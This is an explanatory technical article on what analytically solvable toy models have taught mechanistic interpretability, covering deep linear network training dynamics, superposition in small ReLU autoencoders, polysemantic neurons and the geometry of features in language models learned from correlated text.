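# What analytically solvable toy models have and have not taught interpretability

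## What a solved toy model is and how its predictions are tested

Mechanistic interpretability examines a trained neural network's weights and internal activations to learn how it computes its outputs. The networks of most interest are large language models, which have billions of weights set by training rather than by engineers. Some researchers therefore start with toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial tasks and simple enough for a person to understand completely. A few toy models have a closed-form solution, meaning an explicit formula for the best weights, the loss or the course of training. Deriving the formula requires idealizations, which are simplifying assumptions that are false of real models, such as the assumption that features of the input occur independently. Researchers have to test by experiment whether a result that rests on such assumptions also holds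 in a language model, and the answer has differed from case to case.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The first step is a lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, and this vector is the starting state for its position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe what follows as a running sum. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the current vector h:

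h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its number of dimensions is the width, m. Every component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and each component's output. Real models also rescale the vector between steps (layer normalization), which complicates the sum a little. Toy models often omit the rescaling.

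Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head applies three linear maps to the residual stream to get a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much weight the first gives to the second. The softmax function makes these weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, applies one more linear map and adds the result to the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix and another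 softmax turn the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Training adjusts all these matrices to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. Many toy models use squared error instead. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one small step, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in this process. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity.

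A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, unlike neurons and attention heads, which are parts of the architecture. The usual hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction φᵢ and strength fᵢ, then h ≈ Σ fᵢφᵢ, and the dot product of φᵢ with h is roughly fᵢ. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite the example of word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. It does not require the directions to be perpendicular, so an m-dimensional layer may hold more than m features, with some interference between them. Elhage and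 colleagues built a small autoencoder to study this.

### Four things that people call "solving" a model

Papers on toy models use the word "solved" for four rather different achievements.

One way to solve a toy model is to find the weights that minimize its loss. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) does this for networks of any depth and width that contain no nonlinear functions. Using such a solution to predict the result of training requires assuming that gradient descent reaches those weights, but it can get stuck, or training can end first.

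Deriving the training dynamics removes that assumption, because the formula then gives the weights throughout training, from their starting values to their final ones. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes such a solution for any depth and any data as "a gold standard of understanding deep learning", but nobody has found one that general.

Researchers can also construct a model's weights directly instead of training them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The compiled transformer has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input embeddings. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Such a construction proves that the architecture can do the computation,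 but it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find those weights. Lindner and colleagues say only that such weights "could, in principle, be learned". The compiler gives every variable its own perpendicular set of dimensions, but when they used gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition.

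The last sense is reverse-engineering, which means working out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. The best-known cases are small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, which researchers use to study grokking, and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. These weights did come from training, but the analysis describes only particular runs. A different random start or dataset might give a different result, so predicting what training will produce requires solving for the optimum or the dynamics.

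### A worked example: the two-layer linear network

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics of about the simplest network that has any depth. The network multiplies its input x by two matrices in turn, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns. The loss depends on the product of the matrices, so the gradient for each one contains the other, and the equations of training are nonlinear.

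The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal variance, that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous in time, and that the initial weights are small and already aligned with the structure of the data. Under the assumption about the inputs, what the network can learn depends only on the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each linking one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs with a strength s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as inputs and properties such as "can move" and "has petals" as outputs. The mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates birds from fish, because it accounts for more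 of the data.

With an aligned start the modes do not interact, and each comes down to two numbers: the weight p from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and the weight q from there to the output pattern. Gradient descent then gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ is a unit of time, inversely proportional to the learning rate. If p and q start out equal, their product a = pq, which is the strength of the mode in the network so far, obeys τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). This is the logistic equation of population growth, and its solution from a starting value a₀ is

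a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

While a is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight and both are close to zero. Growth later slows to a stop as the error s − a shrinks. The formula gives the following times for a mode to reach a given share of its final strength. The last row is for a network with one matrix starting from zero, where the solution is s(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

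| Network | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matrices, s = 1, a₀ = 0.001 | 2.4τ | 3.45τ | 4.6τ |
| Two matrices, s = 0.5, a₀ = 0.001 | 4.0τ | 6.2τ | 8.4τ |
| Two matrices, s = 1, a₀ = 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 6.9τ | 8.0τ |
| One matrix, any s | 0.1τ | 0.7τ | 2.3τ |

When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only about 6% of its final strength, so the loss plateaus and drops twice. The equation has no discontinuities, though someone watching the loss might well suspect that something qualitatively new had happened inside the network. Starting from a value a thousand times smaller doubles the wait but leaves the length of the rise at 2.2τ, so shrinking the initial weights can make the transition arbitrarily sharp relative to the wait. The network with one matrix has no plateau and learns all its modes together, so the stages come from depth and do not need a nonlinear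 function.

In this network, every stationary point other than the global optimum is unstable, so training ends at the best solution. But the data determine only the product W₂W₁. The hidden layer can be rotated without changing this product, so two runs can agree on every output while their individual hidden neurons have nothing in common, and no formula could predict what an individual hidden neuron will respond to.

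In 2013 Saxe and colleagues also tested the formula without some of its assumptions. They simulated the linear network from small random weights, where the modes do compete, and then a network with a nonlinear function (tanh) in the hidden layer. The data were 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features drawn from a branching tree. The formula remained a reasonable approximation in both cases, although learning happened somewhat later than predicted. They noted that its agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem. The later paper derives a less obvious prediction, that the network's estimate that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls, which never happens in a network with one matrix. The estimate rises at first because the network learns what animals have in common before it learns to tell birds from fish.

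### Evidence that a result transfers

Finding a similar structure in a large model is the weakest evidence that a toy result holds there. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of similarity: components may do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same time in training, connect to the same neighbours, or occupy the same region of weight space. He tested timing and depth on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in models of every size, but their depth varied considerably more. Two models could thus have "the same" mechanism in one respect but not in another. Trott measured where the heads attend,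 which he notes is not enough to establish what they do.

A causal intervention gets closer to that, because the researcher changes an activation or a weight and measures the effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If some activations in a layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. This still doesn't show that they are the only mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist under a new kind of jailbreak. Published work is often imprecise about these limits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten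 papers and found none with a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. A larger audit of 30 papers found a similar pattern, though some of its exact counts depended on the coding rules.

Closed-form solutions allow a more demanding test because they predict numbers. With the starting value used above, the linear network solution predicts that a mode half as strong as another takes 1.8 times as long to reach its halfway point. A ratio fixed in advance is much less likely to match by chance than the rough shape of a learning curve. Simon and colleagues want theories of deep learning to be judged by such predictions, and they describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative. A matching number is not enough on its own, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve and a theory with enough adjustable constants can fit almost any curve. The most convincing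 cases combine a predicted number with an intervention.

Few large models are available for such tests, because interventions require access to the weights, and predictions about training also require checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their strongest models, so outside researchers rely on open-weight models such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Trott's study uses small models from the Pythia suite, which includes checkpoints and repeated runs. Current open models also differ from the textbook design. Llama 3 uses a gated form of MLP layer, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which only some of the MLP blocks run for each token. A solution derived for a plain ReLU layer does not necessarily apply to either.

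### The dispute over toy models

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large real-world networks. People who build toy models often say the same. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Ziming Liu, who defends toy models, describes a sharper form of the objection in the blog post *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026). According to Liu, critics hold that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons.

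The critics can cite a good example from the history of deep learning theory. If one replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights, training has an exact solution, and very wide networks with a certain scaling of their weights behave like this approximation. But in that regime the hidden activations barely change during training. The network fits its data without learning features, and feature learning is what an interpretability researcher wants to explain. Simon and colleagues, who are optimists about theory, list this as a critical flaw and add that the approximation often overestimates how much data a network needs.

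Liu's answer is to interpolate between toy and real models. Networks and data can each be simple or complex, so a researcher can move from one end to the other by changing one thing at a time. If behaviour differs at the two ends, it must change somewhere in between, and finding that place explains the difference. In one of his examples, a student saw a phenomenon in an image-generating model and reproduced it in a small network on two-dimensional data, but the measure that worked in the small network did not work in the image model. Liu advised keeping the large network and cutting the data to ten images, one per class. He gives no result, so the example shows how one might answer the critics but does not yet answer them. The 2013 simulations, which went from aligned to random weights and then to a nonlinear network, are a small completed case of the same procedure, though even their last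 network is far simpler than a language model.

Others defend small systems as a way to test interpretability methods. Lindner and colleagues point out that it is usually unclear whether an interpretation of a trained transformer is right, because nobody knows what program the transformer has learned. In a compiled model the program is known, and a method that cannot recover it there deserves little trust elsewhere. This argument does not require the toy to resemble a language model closely, although passing the test is weaker evidence that a method works than failing is that it does not.

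Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of whole language models is a long way off and argue that partial theories are useful in the meantime. Their best example is a rule, derived for networks of infinite width, for scaling the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. Engineers who follow it can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, where it stays nearly optimal. The infinite-width theory does not fully explain why this works so well at the widths people use.

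## Storing more features than dimensions in a small autoencoder

A language model could benefit from representing more features than its layers have dimensions, because text has a huge number of properties that help predict the next token, and most of them are absent from most passages. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether gradient descent would exploit this. They could not check in a language model, because nobody has a list of the features it uses, so they built a network whose features they chose themselves.

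### The model

The input is a list x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Feature i is inactive, with xᵢ = 0, with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. All features have the same p and vary independently. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

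x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, so h is the sum of the vectors xᵢWᵢ. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all inputs, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. For a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

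A column of length one passes its own feature through at full strength, and the sum is the interference from all the other features.

One of the first experiments used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was active on every input, the trained network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, the network stored more than five. The less important features shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. With more sparsity, the most important features shared dimensions too. A version without the ReLU stored the top five features at every level of sparsity. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research reproduced these basic results.

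### Why sharing needs the ReLU

Without the ReLU, the biases take care of the features' average values, and the rest of the loss is proportional to

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from Saxe and colleagues' work on linear networks. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Sparsity affects only the constant of proportionality, because a rarer feature causes interference less often but storing it also reduces the loss less, and the two effects cancel.

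*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that when all features are equally important, a linear network cannot achieve a lower loss by sharing dimensions between features than by storing m features separately. The matrix WᵀW, which turns inputs into outputs, has at most m nonzero eigenvalues because h has only m dimensions. Each eigenvalue λ lowers the loss by 2λ − λ² times the variance of one feature, and 2λ − λ² is never more than 1. The total saving is therefore at most the variance of m features. The network reaches this maximum by storing m features in perpendicular directions and dropping the rest, though some overlapping arrangements do equally well. If the importances differ, the best choice is to keep the m most important features.

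With the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features:

L = (1−p)ⁿL₀ + p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ,

where L_k adds up the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀ is zero unless some bias is positive. The term that explains superposition is L₁. Suppose that only feature i is active. The output for any other feature j should be zero, and it is ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢ + bⱼ). If the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, the dot product is negative, and with a zero bias the ReLU returns exactly zero. The interference is free, whereas the linear network would output a negative number and pay for the error. A small positive overlap can also become free if a negative bias pushes the sum below zero. The same bias weakens the readout of feature j when that feature is active, so Wⱼ has to be longer to compensate.

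Sharing then adds to the loss mostly on inputs with two or more active features, and as p falls these become rare faster than inputs with one. With five features and p = 0.05, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and about 2% have more. But this argument requires np, the expected number of active features, to be small, and with 400 features and the same p it is 20. Elhage and colleagues note that if each feature overlaps with only a few others, as it often did in their trained networks, L₁ still matters more than one would expect from np.

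### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is easy to work out by hand. It has two features with importances 1 and I, a single hidden dimension and no biases, so W consists of two numbers. An active feature's squared strength averages 1/3.

If the network keeps only the first feature, with W = [1, 0], its output for the second is always zero, and the expected loss is Ip/3.

If the autoencoder stores the two features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1], then h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. When both are active, which happens with probability p², the output for the stronger feature is too small by the strength of the weaker one, and the output for the weaker feature is zero. Both errors equal the smaller strength, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

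Sharing is therefore better than dropping the second feature when p is below 2I/(1 + I). This threshold is 0.18 for I = 0.1 and 0.67 for I = 0.5, and for I = 1 sharing is better at every p below 1. Sharing depends on features never being negative. If x₁ could be −0.5, the network could not distinguish it from x₂ = 0.5.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the losses for [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] at importances from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. They then trained ten networks at each setting and found the same three regions in about the same places. At the border between two regions, the loss curves of two solutions cross, so the best weights jump from one solution to the other, which they call a phase change.

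Those three are not the only possible solutions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the expected loss of this two-feature network for all weights, still without biases. He found another solution when the features are dense and both are important, with both weights near 1/√2. Each output is then (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two features. For I = 1, an input with one active feature costs 1/6 on average and an input with two costs 1/12, which gives an expected loss of

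2p(1 − p)/6 + p²/12 = p/3 − p²/4.

Opposite directions cost p²/3 when I = 1, so they beat this aligned solution when p is below 4/7.

| Solution for I = 1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 0.0167 | 0.0667 | 0.1667 | 0.2667 |
| Opposite directions | 0.0008 | 0.0133 | 0.0833 | 0.2133 |
| Same direction | 0.0160 | 0.0567 | 0.1042 | 0.1067 |

These formulas compare a few candidates and do not prove that any of them is the global optimum. Weights of exactly 1 and −1 are not quite the best opposite pair. At p = 0.5, scaling both up until their squares equal 1.1 lowers the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0813. Biases also change the thresholds, because a network with a bias can output the average value p/2 for a feature it has dropped, which reduces the loss from dropping it to I(p/3 − p²/4). For I = 0.1, an opposite pair without biases then has a lower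 loss only when p is below 0.16. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates and left out the one in which all three features share the space. McGrath also found settings where the loss has two separate minima, so gradient descent can end at the worse one.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove bounds that hold for every choice of W in a slightly different network. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and use features whose values are symmetric about zero. Superposition works here because cubing shrinks small numbers. An interference of 0.2 becomes 0.008, while a signal of 1 stays at 1. Compared with outputting zeros, a network without superposition can lower the loss by at most an amount proportional to pm. When the network uses the cube, there are more than m³ features, and p is below about 1/m³, the best weights lower the loss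 by an amount proportional to pm³. The bounds do not determine the constants, and for denser features there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

Whether an observer can recover the features depends on the readout method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates this for two on-off features stored in opposite directions. As p, the probability that a feature is on, approaches zero, the ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both features, but the best linear readout recovers only half of it at any p. Researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear function to the activations, so they could get a low score for a feature that the network's own ReLU readout recovers almost perfectly.

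### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much space each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its feature dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has D = 1. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, the two squared dot products are both 1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have dot products of −1/2 with each other, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In both cases D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features in them.

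They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the average number of dimensions per stored feature fell, but it stayed near 1/2 over a wide range. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions:

| D | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) |
| 2/3 | Triangle (three in two) |
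| 1/2 | Opposite pair (two in one) |
| 2/5 | Pentagon (five in two) |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (eight in three) |

The 30-dimensional space had split into perpendicular subspaces of one, two or three dimensions. The features in each subspace formed one small shape and did not interfere with features in other subspaces.

The calculation with one active feature explains part of this. At most 2m nonzero vectors fit into m dimensions if every two must be at least 90 degrees apart, and m opposite pairs reach that limit. Without biases, opposite pairs therefore store as many features as possible with no error when only one feature is active. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so a pentagon needs negative biases to remove the positive interference. If all stored features have length one and all biases are zero, minimizing L₁ means spreading points over a sphere. This resembles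 the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves, and several of the shapes in the table are known solutions.

In one training run, the loss dropped suddenly as individual features jumped between values of D. By the end, every feature was in an opposite pair.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly specific to their toy model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less certain about the geometry. One of their experiments shows how much the shapes depend on the features being identical. They started with five features in two dimensions, which form a regular pentagon at p = 0.05, and changed how often one of them was active. The other four moved away from that feature when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. Once it was rare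 enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped that feature. Correlations between features also distort the shapes.

### A quadratic network with a different geometry

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the best allocation of dimensions in a related network. Its task is to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The expected loss is

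(k − 1) Σ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where k is the kurtosis, which for a feature with mean zero and variance one is the average of its fourth power. Kurtosis is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

When the kurtosis k is 3, both sums in the loss have the same weight, and if all features are equally important, the loss has the same form as the linear autoencoder's, where sharing dimensions gains nothing. Above 3, interference has less weight than representing each feature at the right strength, and features of intermediate importance share dimensions. Below 3, the best solution gives every feature either a whole dimension or none. A feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform around zero has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05 the kurtosis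 is 36, and features share if their importance lies between λ/17.5 and λ, where λ is a cutoff set by the width and the importances of all the features. More important features get a dimension each, and less important ones get none.

Unlike the ReLU autoencoder, this network does not discard negative interference, but the overlap between two features is multiplied by xᵢxⱼ in its output, which is zero unless both are active. In both networks, sparse features can share dimensions with little loss because a feature that is active alone causes little or no interference.

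Scherlis and colleagues call feature dimensionality "capacity" and prove that its sum over all features is at most m. In their quadratic network, the features that share dimensions form one large group with many overlapping directions, and a feature's capacity can take any value between 0 and 1. The ReLU autoencoder splits its features into many small groups, and their capacity often stays at 1/2. This difference matters for interpretability because a researcher can choose axes that each mix only a few features when the groups are small, but cannot when there is one large group. With six features in three dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder also sometimes put a feature in superposition even though it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which the quadratic network never did.

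The prediction that enough sparsity leads to sharing therefore held when the task and activation function changed, but the prediction of small polytopes did not. Searching for triangles and pentagons in a language model would test details of one toy model.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Superposition was originally a hypothesis about polysemantic neurons. The basic autoencoder makes no prediction about individual neurons, because its hidden layer, like that of the two-layer linear network, can be rotated without changing any output. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied a ReLU to h, which makes the hidden layer's axes special. They trained this version with ten features and five neurons, 1,000 times for each setting, and examined the run with the lowest loss. Each neuron represented one feature when features were dense, and more neurons became polysemantic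 as features became sparser. Elhage and colleagues consider this version a weak toy model because the extra ReLU does nothing useful for the task. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, and the neurons then behave linearly.

Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but so can other causes. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features along perpendicular directions in two dimensions. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular and there are as many dimensions as features.

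Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that training can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because the starting weights are random, two unrelated features may by chance have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the loss penalizes total activation, training concentrates each feature on its strongest neuron, so both end up on that one. If their weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU prevents interference when only one is active, as in an opposite pair. The loss then does almost nothing to push the two features onto different neurons, as long as they are rarely active together. The paper also shows that noise in the neurons can cause polysemanticity.

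Such collisions should produce roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons in a layer with n features and m neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron, and half of those that share a neuron have opposite signs. For 256 features, this gives about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The estimate assumes that features do not occur together. If they were often active together, gradient descent would tend to separate them.

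To prove superposition in a language model, a researcher would have to show that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Finding polysemantic neurons in the layer doesn't prove this.

### The assumptions behind the solution

The autoencoder is simple enough to analyse because of several idealizations:

- All features have the same importance and the same sparsity. The regular shapes depend on this, and a single feature with a different frequency is enough to deform a pentagon or break it up.
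- Features are independent. This is why two given features are active together with probability p² in the two-feature calculation. If they always occurred together, the probability would be p, and opposite directions would lose their advantage over dropping one of them.
- Each feature is a single nonnegative number along a single direction, and the experimenter knows the complete list of features in advance. In a language model, researchers have to infer the features from the activations.
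- The same matrix writes the features into the hidden layer and reads them out. In a language model, a later layer can read along a different direction from the one in which an earlier layer wrote.
- The task is to reconstruct the input with a small squared error. This loss counts every small false reading on an inactive feature, which is why the linear network gains nothing from sharing. A language model has to predict the next token, so it needs only those features that help with prediction, and it has to compute new features from the ones it has stored.

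## How correlated text changes the geometry of features

Words in real text do not occur independently and are not interchangeable, unlike the features that form regular shapes in the small autoencoder. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Researchers have found that features in language models form clusters, circles and curves rather than small separate polytopes. Work from 2026 derives several of these shapes from measurable statistics of text.

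### Clusters, circles and curves in language models

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that in language models the directions for related topics tend to lie close together. This is odd if a network spreads its features out to limit interference.

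Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Under their definition, a set of dimensions forms a single feature if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, grouped nearby dictionary directions, and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in the right order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. The circles usually lay in the second and third components, while the first measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to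 a cone. They searched 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and could not explain why so few groups besides these were interpretable.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. They then changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month. They fitted a linear map from its top five principal components to a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points on and off the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

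GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly. So a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic, which suggests that they arise for some other reason.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more complicated curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last break, although its input consists of tokens. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which traced out a single twisting curve. Ten dictionary features covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, with wider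 ranges at higher counts.

The model uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains it, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation in the six dimensions with the average activation for another count changed the model's prediction of a line break. They explain the shape as a compromise, since one dimension would not separate the counts well enough and 150 perpendicular dimensions would be wasteful.

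### The same autoencoder with real words

Prieto and colleagues kept the ReLU autoencoder but drew its data from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding common function words. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. There are about 1.6 million training samples. The features are still known in advance, as in the original toy model, but their frequencies and correlations now come from text.

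Correlation can make interference useful. Suppose a model represents two words in one dimension, and the words always occur together, so x₁ = x₂. Opposite directions are then useless because h = x₁ − x₂ is always zero. But if both words share the same direction, as in McGrath's solution, each output is the average of x₁ and x₂, which is the correct value. Half of each output comes from the word itself and half is interference from the other word.

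The same thing happens with many features if the data vary in only a few dimensions. Consider a linear autoencoder and subtract each feature's average first. The best P = WᵀW is then the projection onto the top m principal components of the data. If the data vary in no more than m dimensions, this projection leaves every input unchanged, so Px = x. Writing this out for feature i gives

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ = xᵢ,

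and the interference is therefore

Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ.

Interference from correlated features can be proportional to a feature's signal and make up for the feature's short direction. For example, if twelve month features varied only within the plane of a circle, the squared length of each feature's direction, ‖Wᵢ‖², would be 1/6, and five sixths of every reading would come from the other eleven months.

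Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalizes the sum of the squared weights, favors short directions. For the autoencoder this sum is Σ‖Wᵢ‖², the trace of P. A projection onto m dimensions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its trace is m. A network that relies on the ReLU to discard interference needs a direction of length about one for each feature, which makes the sum about n. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 for the projection and roughly 10,000 for the network that relies on the ReLU. However, real text varies in more than m dimensions, and the projection loses whatever lies outside the m it keeps. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the resulting false readings, so a network can combine both methods.

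Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated features, but only in simple groups. According to Prieto and colleagues, every principal component of that data had substantial variance, so a projection would have merged correlated features that the network had to distinguish.

Correlated data alone do not guarantee that an autoencoder will arrange features in a circle. In a test with twelve artificial "months," the arrangement depended on the number of dimensions. Each sample starts from a random time of year, and months closer to that time are more likely to be switched on. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same circular arrangement as a linear one. From six to ten dimensions, it stored the months in opposite pairs, the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had found. With twelve, every month had its own perpendicular direction. Six is also the smallest number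 of dimensions in which twelve features fit into opposite pairs, so the circle disappeared as soon as the pairs could fit.

On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words by topic, such as sports or proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98 (1 would mean it explained all the variance). Recovering the months therefore did not require the ReLU, as it does for features in opposite pairs.

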